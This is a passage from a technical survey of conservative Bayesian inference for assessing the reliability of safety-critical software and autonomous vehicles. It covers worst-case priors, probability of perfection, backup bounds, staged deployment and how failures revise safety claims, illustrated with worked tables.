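Developers set ε as their goal. Zhao and colleagues use 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile in their main example, a hundredth of the 2013 rate for American drivers, and mention a proposal for a thousandth. θ is the assessor's judgement of how likely it is that the engineers met the goal. It should already be fairly high before anyone allows the vehicle onto public roads.

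Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that long operation later showed to be free of safety faults, and then lower it somewhat for doubts about the data. Formal verification of the new system helps to show that it belongs in that group. But a proof shows only that a program meets its written requirements, so it does not protect against hazards that the requirements omit.

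Failure-free simulation can raise θ further if hazards appear in the simulator about as often as on the road. The assessor must also keep those runs out of the later test record, or the same successes will be counted twice.

Past trends are a more doubtful source. Companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads report disengagements, which occur when a human driver takes over. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. They oppose basing a safety decision directly on such a forecast but consider it a proper source for a prior if the data can be cleaned. The data need cleaning because drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes neither driver nor vehicle notices a hazard. The latest software update may also have changed the trend. Few people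 have checked whether these models' "99% confidence" forecasts come true 99% of the time.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends structured expert elicitation to turn all this evidence into a number. An interviewer may describe several patterns of success and failure and ask the experts how much each would surprise them. Analysts used formal elicitation in NUREG-1150, a set of American nuclear risk assessments, where there was too little experimental evidence. The procedure is meant to reduce bias and leave a record that others can examine. Salako and Muhammad do not claim that it finds a correct value of θ, and they advise trying other values if several seem defensible.

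Expert judgments about very low failure rates are hard to score. A weather forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but an expert who is 90% confident that a vehicle's fatality rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per mile may never learn whether it is.

### A probability of being fault-free

If ε is zero, θ is the probability that the system has no faults that its operational profile could expose. The probability-of-perfection studies call such a system perfect, and a claim of perfection is attractive for equipment that must never fail in its lifetime. In the 2015 study's example, X must be about 10⁻⁴ for 99% confidence in 100 failure-free demands, and about 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the system is fault-free has 99% confidence in any number of failure-free demands.

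The claim also suits the evidence that engineers collect. If a program is simple enough, it can be easier to believe that they got it entirely right than that they left faults which cause failure only once in a billion hours. Zhao and colleagues think formal verification could support a value of θ, but they have no method for converting a proof into a probability.

Testing adds surprisingly little. In the 2015 study, the assessor gives θ and one further number, the probability d that X is at least some value y. After n failure-free demands, the lowest probability of perfection that these beliefs allow is

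θ / (1 − d + d(1 − y)^n)

With θ = 0.9, d = 0.05 and y = 0.001, 10,000 failure-free demands raise the probability of perfection from 90% to 94.7%. Further testing cannot raise it above 0.9/0.95, which also rounds to 94.7%. The remaining 5% is the probability that X lies between 0 and 0.001. The worst-case prior places that probability at values of X so close to zero that no test could reveal the fault.

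Zhao and colleagues therefore propose excluding priors that any reasonable assessor would reject. These include priors that put a lump of probability at one exact non-zero value, unless a known cause such as a leap second explains it, and priors with gaps between possible values. To illustrate, they describe the non-zero values with a Beta distribution. The least favourable Beta distribution has a tall spike beside zero and gives almost the same answer as before. When they rule out that shape too, the same 10,000 demands give a 99.3% probability of perfection.

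Both calculations use the same test record, so the whole gain from 94.7% to 99.3% comes from restrictions on the prior. Zhao and colleagues present the Beta family only as an illustration of the method. They insist that the assessor reject unreasonable priors before seeing the test results, because rejecting them afterwards would amount to choosing the conclusion.

A belief that a program is perfect can also be unjustified because poor records hide its failures. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, studies the pair of programs from the previous section, a complex program A and a simple backup B that might be perfect. A single failure of B disproves its perfection, but operators who record only whether the pair failed will miss B's failure whenever A handled the demand correctly.

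Separate records cause a different problem. The cautious assumption in that analysis was that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Under that assumption, if A fails and B succeeds on the same demand, B must be perfect, so one such event makes the assessor certain that the pair will never fail. Popov calls results of this kind counterintuitive. The assumption was safe for calculating an upper bound on the pair's failure probability but is a poor basis for learning about B.

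### Learning from earlier systems

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee introduced the idea that a development process selects a program at random. This idea is useful when the same process has already produced other programs, though it seemed to add nothing for a single program. In the 2018 study, Zhao and colleagues treat the fraction of perfect programs among all those the process could produce as unknown, and learn about it from the service records of earlier products.

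The first model assumes that every imperfect product has a 0.001 probability of failing on each demand. The assessor starts with a 5% probability that fewer than 90% of products are perfect, and a 10% probability that fewer than 99% are. If ten products each complete 10,000 demands without failure, the first probability falls to 2.1%. With fifty such products, it falls to 0.05%. Running the original ten for a million demands each makes almost no difference, because nearly any imperfect product would already have failed within 10,000 demands.

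Real imperfect products fail at different rates, some so low that a clean record cannot distinguish them from perfect ones. The second model therefore adds R, the probability that a new product is imperfect but would still pass all n tests. When the assessor stated only one belief about the fraction of perfect products and one about R, seeing ten products pass every test raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%.

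This surprising increase follows from the stated beliefs, which allow a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of products are perfect and the rest are too reliable to fail in the tests. Products from such a process never fail a test, so each failure-free record makes the process more credible.

The assessor can get a useful answer by adding a second belief about the fraction of perfect products and an absolute upper limit on R. Zhao and colleagues imagine a nuclear operator and a regulator negotiating over these numbers, with flawless records from fifty products. The operator starts with a 5% doubt and the regulator with 10%. If they limit R to 0.0095 and 0.0098 respectively, their doubts fall to 0.05% and 0.12%. If the regulator will accept only a limit of 0.098, its doubt rises to 11%. The conclusion then depends mainly on how many imperfect products could have gone unnoticed, and the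 flawless records provide very little evidence about that number.

The earlier products must also be similar to the new one. Zhao and colleagues' best case is a product line from one company, with the same team, tools and verification, and comparable budgets and deadlines. An assessor could enlarge the sample by including every product that followed an industry standard, but some companies may be better than others, some may report failures badly, and the assessor may have heard mostly about the successes.

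Few companies have fifty similar safety systems. A component installed in many industrial plants could supply more records, because each plant has its own operational profile. The assessor would then need to argue that the new plant belongs to the same population as the old ones.

### Limits on how good or bad the system can be

A floor, p_l, is a value that the assessor is certain X cannot fall below. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ for fatalities per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if all the software is perfect. They would estimate the floor from statistics on such accidents. An assessor who believes the software is fault-free can still set a positive floor on X for the whole vehicle, but not for the software alone.

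Floors for classifiers have weaker support. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors, and estimates of the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on given data. This evidence makes a very small floor plausible but does not establish a particular value. If an assessor is unwilling to rule out lower values, Salako and Muhammad advise reducing the floor, to zero where necessary.

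An unjustified floor on the failure probability can make a claim too favourable, even though it seems pessimistic because it rules out an extremely good system. In conservative Bayesian inference, every extra constraint removes some priors from consideration, and the worst result among those left can only stay the same or improve.

A θ of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that the developers missed their goal, and the basic statement allows X to be 1 in that case. A backup upper bound is a second statement about how high X could be, and it has to hold even if the argument for θ is wrong. The 2015 study uses a mild form, with θ = 0.9 and d = 0.05, in which the assessor is 90% confident in perfection and 95% confident that X is below 0.001. In a stronger form, the assessor would be certain that X is below some higher bound. Such a bound limits the risk that the operator accepts early in service, before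 much evidence has accumulated.

The evidence for a backup bound must not depend on the main argument. If the main argument rests on verification, a moderate amount of testing on the finished system could supply that evidence. But the testing and the verification will fail together if the testers and verifiers worked from the same incomplete list of hazards.

A human safety driver can also limit the harm in road trials. But that limit applies to the vehicle and driver together, so it no longer holds without the driver. It may also weaken during the trials. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to trust the automation more as it improves and to become less ready to intervene.

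### A verifiable monitor and an end-to-end learned system

In one design that Salako and Muhammad describe, a learned system proposes each manoeuvre, a separate monitor approves or rejects it, and a fallback system takes over when necessary. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. An assessor has much less evidence to support prior knowledge about the end-to-end design.

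| Possible support for θ | Vehicle with a simple monitor | End-to-end learned vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Engineers can check the monitor against written rules | Engineers can prove limited properties of the network, but there are no written driving rules to check |
| Similar earlier systems | Monitors that the same team built and verified in the same way | Earlier networks, though retraining can change the failure region |
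| Simulation | Can concentrate on the situations in which the monitor must act | Has to cover the whole of driving |

An assessor could still give the end-to-end vehicle a high θ after extensive simulation, but a flaw in the simulator would then undermine most of the prior. A verified monitor gives support that is partly independent of the simulator.

The advantage is smaller if the monitor depends on the learned system. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor receives a list of tracked objects and the proposed manoeuvre. If learned perception software produces that list and misses a pedestrian, even a perfectly programmed monitor will approve the manoeuvre. Confidence in the monitor's code is therefore not the same as θ for the vehicle. Each update to the learned system may also change the dangerous situations the monitor must handle.

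### One prior statement and its evidence

The record below is for a hypothetical driverless cart that carries goods around a factory yard. A neural network steers it. A separate monitor, which uses no machine learning, brakes the cart when a laser scanner detects anything within stopping distance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior statement | Before trials in the yard, the probability is 0.90 that X ≤ 10⁻⁴, where X is the probability of a collision in one mile |
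| Earlier systems | The same team built 20 carts with this monitor for other yards. Each drove at least 50,000 miles, and 19 had no collision |
| Verification | Engineers proved that the monitor commands braking whenever the scanner reports an object within stopping distance |
| How the assessor chose θ | 19/20 = 0.95, lowered to 0.90 because the yards' owners reported their own collisions |
| Weakest link | The scanner sweeps a single plane 20 cm above the ground |

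Fifty thousand miles is long enough to be informative, because a cart with an X above 10⁻⁴ would have had less than a 1% chance of driving that far without a collision. The reduction from 0.95 to 0.90 is a judgement, and another assessor might choose 0.85.

The scanner is a more serious problem. Forklifts work in the new yard, and they sometimes stop with their forks raised a metre high. The scanner cannot detect the raised forks, so the proof about braking does not apply to them. If there were no forklifts in the 20 earlier yards, the service records do not cover this hazard either. The assessor should withdraw the 0.90 until the team fits a scanner that covers the full height of the cart or the factory keeps forklifts off the cart's route.

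## Calculating the worst-case claim after failure-free operation

Suppose the team fits the factory cart with a scanner that covers its full height, and the assessor again gives a probability of 0.90 that X, the chance of a collision in one mile, is at most 10⁻⁴. The cart then drives 830 miles around the yard without a collision. The assessor wants to claim that X is at most 10⁻³, which is weaker than the engineering goal but good enough for the factory. The lowest posterior probability of this claim consistent with the assessor's 0.90 prior judgment is 95%.

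### Finding the worst-case prior

Finding that figure is an optimisation problem. Among all priors F with Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ, the assessor looks for the one that makes Pr(X ≤ p) smallest after n demands without failure. The posterior confidence in the claim is

A / (A + B)

where A is the integral of (1 − x)^n dF(x) over the values of x up to p, and B is the same integral over the values above p. The confidence falls when A gets smaller or B gets larger.

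The worst case is the prior that gives the claim the lowest posterior probability among those the assessor's statement allows. The statement requires a probability of θ between 0 and ε. The likelihood (1 − x)^n falls as x rises, so this probability adds least to A when it is all at ε. The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so in the worst case it must all lie above p. Failure-free operation would be much less likely at values well above p, so the remaining probability lies just above p.

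The worst-case prior has only two points because spreading the probability over a range would not help the opponent. The likelihood for a spread-out probability is an average of the likelihoods in its range, which is never more extreme than the most extreme of them. Zhao and colleagues prove the result by replacing the probability in each range with a single point that has the same effect, showing that emptying the range between ε and p always lowers the confidence, and then moving the two remaining points to their worst positions.

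Strictly, no single prior is the worst. Probability placed exactly at p would satisfy the claim, so the opponent must place it above p but can always move it closer. The reported confidence is the limit as the location of that probability approaches p.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, and that the worst-case prior is only an unfavourable way to read the evidence within those constraints. Nobody believes that the cart's X must be either 10⁻⁴ or slightly above 10⁻³.

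### How many failure-free demands a claim needs

With the two points in place, the worst-case confidence is

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

It is easier to see what the testing does if we write this as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

The first factor comes from the prior and the second from the test record. For small ε and p the second factor is very nearly e^(n(p − ε)). Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free demands for a required confidence c:

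n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

For the cart, ln(0.95/0.05) is 2.944 and ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.197. The difference is 0.747, and dividing it by 0.0009 gives 830 miles. The classical 3/p rule would require about 3,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues use the same values of ε, θ and p for vehicles on farms and industrial sites to show that the amount of testing needed can be feasible when the requirement is modest.

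The prior odds were 9, and the 830 miles raised them to 19, a factor of only 2.1. The floor p_l does not appear in the formula, although it matters once there has been a failure.

### Fatality-free miles for an autonomous vehicle

In a 2016 study, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used classical statistics to calculate how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile in 2013. By the RAND method, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher.

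Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, made the same claim using a partial prior. Their engineering goal is a hundredth of the human rate, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p − ε is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. With θ = 0.9 the vehicles need

(2.944 − 2.197) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

With θ = 0.1, the logarithm of the prior odds is −2.197, so the two terms add together and the required distance is 476 million miles. An assessor who doubts that the developers met their goal therefore needs more driving than the RAND study requires, while one who is fairly confident needs much less.

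The next table shows the formula's results for other distances, all for the claim that the fatality rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

| Fatality-free miles | Worst-case confidence, θ = 0.9 | Worst-case confidence, θ = 0.1 | Classical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 million | 91.8% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| 69 million | 95.0% | 19.0% | 52.9% |
| 100 million | 96.4% | 24.6% | 66.4% |
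| 200 million | 98.7% | 49.0% | 88.7% |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 68.4% | 95.0% |
| 476 million | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.4% |

The more confident assessor is 90% sure of the claim before the vehicles have driven, and 69 million miles raise that to 95%. The same miles take the less confident assessor from 10% to 19%. The driving multiplies both assessors' odds by 2.1, so it is equally strong evidence for both. The less confident assessor needs 476 million miles to reach 95%, rather than 69 million, only because of a lower θ.

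The percentages in the classical column are not probabilities that the claim is true, so they mean something different from those in the other two columns.

Waymo, an American developer of driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. If one unchanging design had driven all those miles without a fatality, they would have raised the more confident assessor's figure from 90% to 91.8%. Safety drivers usually supervised such tests, so these miles are weaker evidence about the vehicle than miles with nobody at the wheel. A fleet needs a few hundred million driverless miles before the result no longer depends mainly on the choice between θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1.

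### Claims close to the engineering goal

The advantage over the classical method shrinks as the claimed bound p approaches the engineering goal ε. With θ = 0.9, the vehicles need about 6.9 billion fatality-free miles to support a bound of 2ε, compared with 13.7 billion under the classical 3/p rule. For a bound of 1.1ε, they need about 69 billion, compared with 25 billion under the classical rule. The two methods require the same mileage at a bound of about 1.33ε.

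This is because the record has to distinguish an X of ε from an X just above p. When these values are nearly equal, almost any record is about as likely under one value as under the other. If p equals ε, no record can distinguish them, and the worst-case confidence stays at θ however long the record gets.

If the claimed bound p is below ε, the worst-case prior can put all of the probability θ between p and ε. This satisfies the prior statement but gives the claim zero prior probability. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so the worst-case confidence in the claim remains zero after any amount of driving.

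The assessor said only that X was probably at most ε, which is consistent with values well below ε being impossible. The result can still look perverse. If X were 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, we would expect about 109 fatalities in a trillion miles of driving, and if there were none, everyone would conclude that the developers had done better than their goal. Zhao and colleagues regard this conservatism as a strength, because the method does not claim more than the stated beliefs support. An assessor with evidence for a stricter bound can state a prior belief in that too, and the worst case will improve.

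### The chance of failure on the next demand

Engineers assessing a whole plant often want a single failure probability for each component to put into a larger calculation. A claim such as "95% confidence that the failure probability X is below 10⁻³" is awkward to use this way. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines a shortcut seen in practice, in which an expert who is 99% confident that X is below 10⁻⁵ decides that it must be safe to treat X as 10⁻³.

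The relevant quantity is the probability of failure on the next demand, which is the mean of X. Before any testing, the opponent makes the mean as large as possible by putting θ at ε and the rest at X = 1, a system that always fails. The worst case is

θε + (1 − θ)

For the expert in the example, this is 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01, or about 0.01, so the shortcut was wrong by a factor of ten. No claim can be smaller than the doubt, 1 − θ, because the doubt is added in full. To claim 10⁻³ from a belief that X is below 10⁻⁴, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief.

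A single success rules out X = 1, so the opponent has to move the second point down to some value z. A high z makes the next failure likely, but a system with a high X would probably have failed already. A very low z is easy to reconcile with the record but does little harm. After n failure-free demands, the opponent chooses the z that maximises

[θε(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)z(1 − z)^n] / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^n]

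When the doubt is small, the best choice is close to ε + 1/n. The worst-case chance of failure is then roughly ε + 0.37(1 − θ)/(θn), so the part due to doubt falls in proportion to the number of demands. Bishop and colleagues calculated exact values for ε = 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | θ = 0.90 | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
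| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The first few demands make the most difference. The expert who wanted to treat X as 10⁻³ would need only four failure-free demands, after which the worst case is about 0.0008. Four tests are very little evidence about a failure probability of one in a thousand, but they are enough here because the 99% belief already supports a low failure probability. The tests only have to make it unlikely that the system fails on a large share of its demands.

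The worst case never falls below ε, for the same reason as before. Bishop and colleagues call this too conservative, since most experts would come to believe X is much lower after enough successes. They considered asking the expert for a second belief, about some value smaller than ε, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities, so they preferred to let the expert give a probability α that the system is fault-free. In the table below, the expert always has 95% confidence that X is at most 0.0005, and only the share of that 95% placed on X = 0 changes.

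| Prior probability of being fault-free | Worst-case chance of failure, no tests | After 50 successes | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| not stated | 0.0505 | 0.00088 | 0.00052 |
| 0.1 | 0.0504 | 0.00082 | 0.00043 |
| 0.5 | 0.0502 | 0.00061 | 0.00019 |
| 0.9 | 0.0500 | 0.00040 | 0.000027 |

The four priors are almost indistinguishable before testing. After the same 1,000 successes, the results differ by a factor of nearly twenty. An expert who wants to claim the figure in the bottom row has to justify the 0.9.

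### Risk early in service

Safety claims sometimes turn out to be wrong even after long and expensive analysis. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Nobody can be certain that an analysis hasn't left out a hazard or made a false assumption. They argue that risk assessments should include the probability that the safety claim is false, which current assessments seldom do.

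A backup bound, as described in the previous section, limits how high X could be in that case. If the assessor is sure that X is at most q, the worst-case chance of an accident on the first demand is

θε + (1 − θ)q

In their example, the accident probability claimed in a safety case is 10⁻⁹ per flight, the assessor is 99% confident in that claim, and the backup bound is 10⁻³. The sum is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt multiplied by the backup bound, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would barely reduce the risk to the first passengers. Higher confidence or a lower backup bound would reduce it more.

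Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the argument with hypothetical frequencies. If 90% of newly certified airliner models had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% had a probability of 10⁻², a passenger on a new model would face a risk of about 10⁻³. To use the method, a regulator would need to know how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect this information.

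The backup bound is useful only at the start. The next table shows the worst-case chance of an accident on the next mission for an assessor who is 80% confident that X is at most 10⁻⁵.

| Accident-free missions | No backup bound | X certainly at most 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00021 |
| 10 | 0.0080 | 0.00021 |
| 100 | 0.00085 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000 | 0.000094 | 0.000094 |
| 10,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000018 |

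After n missions, the opponent wants to put the doubtful 20% of probability on a failure probability per mission near 1/n. The backup bound prevents this while 1/n is above 10⁻³. After about 1,000 missions, the opponent would choose a value below the bound anyway, so the operating record limits the risk at least as well as the backup argument does. But without the backup argument, the operator would have had to accept a possible 20% chance of an accident on the first mission.

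### Increasing the size of a fleet in stages

Regulators and manufacturers often introduce a new system in small numbers and watch it closely. Bishop and colleagues describe this as a way to "bootstrap" confidence in its safety, because each period of safe operation justifies more exposure in the next. Strigini (2023) lists controlling the risk to the whole fleet among the sensible responses to doubt about safety claims.

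The figures in the last table show how such a plan could work. Suppose the operator limits the worst-case expected number of accidents in each stage to 0.1. The expected number is the number of missions multiplied by the mean of X. At the start, with the backup bound, the worst-case mean is 0.000208, so the first stage can have 480 missions. If they all end safely, the worst-case mean falls to about 0.000143, and the second stage can have about 700. If those also end safely, the third stage can have about 1,200, and after a safe third stage the fourth can have about 2,200.

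Without a backup bound, the plan could not begin, because the expected number of accidents in a single mission would already be 0.2. If the operator launched all of the roughly 4,600 missions at once, the worst-case expected number of accidents would be almost 1, because most of the missions would take place before anyone had learned from the others.

The calculation assumes that later missions resemble earlier ones and that monitoring catches every accident. Operators also watch for near misses, which can expose a false safety claim before anyone is hurt.

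### Surviving the next m demands

An operator may care more about getting through the next year, or the system's whole life, without a failure than about the next demand. The assessor then averages the chance of surviving m more demands, (1 − x)^m, over the posterior, and the opponent now tries to minimize that average.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, solved this for an assessor whose only belief is a probability P₀ that the system is fault-free. The opponent puts the remaining 1 − P₀ at a single value z, and the chance of surviving m demands after n successes is

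[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − z)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − z)^n]

If z is close to 1, one success almost proves that the system is fault-free, and if z is close to 0, the system will hardly ever fail. The worst-case value of z lies between these extremes and depends on how far ahead the assessor is looking. When n is large, the result depends only on the ratio of m to n.

| Future demands | Worst-case survival, P₀ = 0.5 | Worst-case survival, P₀ = 0.9 |
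|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many as in the past | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many as in the past | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| Without limit | 50% | 90% |

Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a car model. Suppose the fleet has run for a year without a failure of that system, and the assessor initially gave a 50% probability (P₀) that the system was fault-free. If the fleet stays the same size, the probability of another year without a failure is at least 83%. For much longer future periods, this lower bound falls back towards P₀.

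This way of stating the claim suits a system that can be tested more times than it will be used in service. A reactor protection system might have to act 100 times in its life. After 1,000 successful test demands, an assessor with P₀ = 0.9 can give it at least a 99.6% chance of never failing in service. With P₀ = 0.5 the figure is 97.4%, so in this case the testing offsets much of the difference between the priors.

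### A different worst case for each claim

Salako and Muhammad solved the survival problem for any number of prior statements. The assessor divides the values of X into adjoining ranges and gives each a probability. When there have been no failures, the solution depends on one value, y*. The opponent moves the probability in each range as close to y* as that range allows. Ranges below y* have their probability at the upper end and ranges above it have theirs at the lower end, while the range that contains y* has its probability exactly there. The worst-case chance of surviving m demands after n successes is then

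(1 − y*)^m × (n + m)/n

Both y* and this probability are unknown at first, but a computer can find them by guessing one, working out the other and repeating until the two are consistent with each other.

In the simplest case the assessor makes one statement, which gives two ranges of failure probability. The next table shows the worst case for four claims, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 failure-free demands. In every row, 90% of the prior probability is at 0.0001 and only the position of the other 10% changes.

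| Claim | Worst position of the other 10% | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|
| X is at most 0.001 | just above 0.00100 | 95.7% confidence |
| The next demand succeeds | 0.00114 | 0.00014 chance of failure |
| The next 1,000 demands succeed | 0.00082 | 88.1% chance |
| The next 10,000 demands succeed | 0.00035 | 34.1% chance |

A system with an X of 0.00035 had about a 70% chance of passing the 1,000 tests, so passing them is only weak evidence against that value. Such a system is unlikely to fail on the next demand but will probably fail within 10,000. This possibility therefore weakens the longest claim the most, but barely affects the claim about the next demand.

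Suppose an assessor works out the prior for surviving 10,000 demands and also uses it for the first claim, since it is "the conservative prior". Both of its points are below 0.001, so the assessor would conclude with 100% confidence that X is at most 0.001, when the stated beliefs support only 95.7%. Zhao and colleagues show the same error in their vehicle example and note that it always leads to optimism, because the right worst-case prior gives the least favourable result by definition, and any other prior that fits the constraints gives an equal or more favourable one.

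Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a very pessimistic prior can also lead to a very optimistic conclusion as the evidence changes. Before any tests, the worst prior for the next demand puts the doubtful probability at X = 1. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0005, an assessor who kept that prior after one success would conclude that X was certainly 0.0005. The correct worst case in the earlier table is 0.0268, more than fifty times higher.

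Bishop and colleagues also warned that a prior chosen for one measure would not generally be conservative for another, but their own tables have this problem. Beside each worst-case chance of failure, they give a probability that the system is fault-free, which they calculate from the same prior and describe as conservative. For a 0.9 prior probability of being fault-free, 95% confidence that X is at most 0.0005, and 1,000 successes, they get 96.3%. But the worst case for a claim of perfection, as in the previous section, places the 5% of prior probability that lies between zero and 0.0005 just above zero. The formula given there yields only 91.8%.

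They gave this warning when discussing a shortcut for long periods of operation, which treats the worst-case chance of failure on one demand as the known value of X. Treating X as known is conservative here, as it was in the earlier comparison for long series of demands. In the example above, the shortcut gives about a 25% chance of surviving 10,000 demands, while the correct worst case is 34%.

More detailed prior statements leave the opponent fewer priors to choose from. Salako and Muhammad show how much this can matter, using a uniform prior as the example. An assessor who accepts the whole prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the same claim needs 46,861. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous,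 the worst case approaches the result for the whole prior, so the roughly tenfold difference comes from details of the uniform prior that the three statements leave out.

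## Revising the claim after a failure or a change to the system

Suppose the factory cart has driven its 830 miles without a collision, and the assessor has claimed with 95% confidence that X is at most 10⁻³. In the next mile the cart hits a pallet. The formula behind that claim applies only to records without failures, as did all the early work on CBI. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with failures because vehicles that use machine learning sometimes crash. A change to the software raises a different problem, because the cart drove its earlier miles with the old version.

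### How one failure moves the worst case

The likelihood of a record with one failure in n demands is

x(1 − x)^(n−1)

The likelihood of a record with one failure is zero at x = 0, rises to a peak at x = 1/n and then falls. A record without failures always favours lower values of X, but a record with one failure also counts against very low values, because a nearly perfect system would probably not have failed yet.

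The worst-case prior still has two points. The probability θ must lie between the floor p_l and the engineering goal ε. Because the likelihood has a single peak, the record is least likely at one end of that range, and the worst-case prior puts θ there. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed bound p, unless the observed failure rate is higher than p. In that case, it puts 1 − θ at the observed rate, where the record is most likely.

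Suppose the cart's assessor is certain that X is at least 10⁻⁶, because a wheel could come off however good the controls are. Before the collision, the worst-case prior had 90% of its probability at 10⁻⁴. After the collision, it has that 90% at 10⁻⁶, where one collision in 831 miles has a likelihood of only about 10⁻⁶, and the other 10% at 1/831, where the likelihood is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-case confidence that X is at most 10⁻³ falls from 95% to 2%. If the 90% had stayed at 10⁻⁴, the confidence would have fallen only to 65%.

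A failure therefore reduces confidence in the claim more if the assessor's statement allows the cart to be extremely good. The statement then permits a prior in which the developers either built an almost perfect cart or missed their target. An almost perfect cart is unlikely to have hit a pallet so soon, so the collision suggests they missed it. To restore 95% confidence, the cart would need about 6,800 more miles without a collision, eight times the distance that supported the original claim.

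### The vehicle study with fatalities

Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for autonomous vehicles, using their earlier goal of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and floor of p_l = 10⁻¹⁵ fatalities per mile. The table gives the total miles that would support each bound with 95% confidence.

| Method | One fatality, bound 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 fatalities, bound 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical hypothesis test | 2.43 × 10⁸ | 4.97 × 10⁹ |
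| Uniform prior | 1.15 × 10⁹ | 6.40 × 10⁹ |
| Jeffreys prior | 9.48 × 10⁸ | 6.33 × 10⁹ |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 3.88 × 10⁹ | 7.89 × 10¹⁰ |

With no fatalities, CBI would need only about 186 million miles for the bound in the middle column. One fatality multiplies that by 21.

The classical row looks far more favourable than it should because its figures are for an easier test. They match a test of whether a fleet with a true rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ does better than American drivers, whose rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. An exact classical 95% bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one fatality would require about 1.15 billion miles, practically the same as under the uniform prior.

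The fair comparison is therefore between 1.15 billion miles and 3.88 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the larger figure as serving public safety, on the grounds that CBI involves no hidden optimistic assumptions. But most of the difference comes from the floor. If the 90% were placed at ε instead, CBI would need about 1.09 billion miles.

The case with 43 fatalities represents a later period, when many people use the vehicles. A fleet with a rate of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% below the human rate, would have about 43 fatalities in the 4.97 billion miles of the classical test. CBI requires 78.9 billion miles with the same number of deaths, so the observed rate would be one-sixteenth of the bound the assessor wants to claim. Each fatality is strong evidence against the nearly perfect vehicle in the worst-case prior, and it takes a great deal of safe driving to outweigh 43 of them.

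### How many miles offset one fatality

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose vehicles have driven some distance without a fatality and then have one. Investigators find no fault in the design. The company attributes the death to bad luck, keeps its prior and asks to continue testing until the evidence supports the same claim as before. The next table applies their formula with θ = 0.9 and 95% confidence.

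| Miles before the fatality | Bound those miles supported | Further fatality-free miles to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 66 billion |
| 100 billion | 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 billion |

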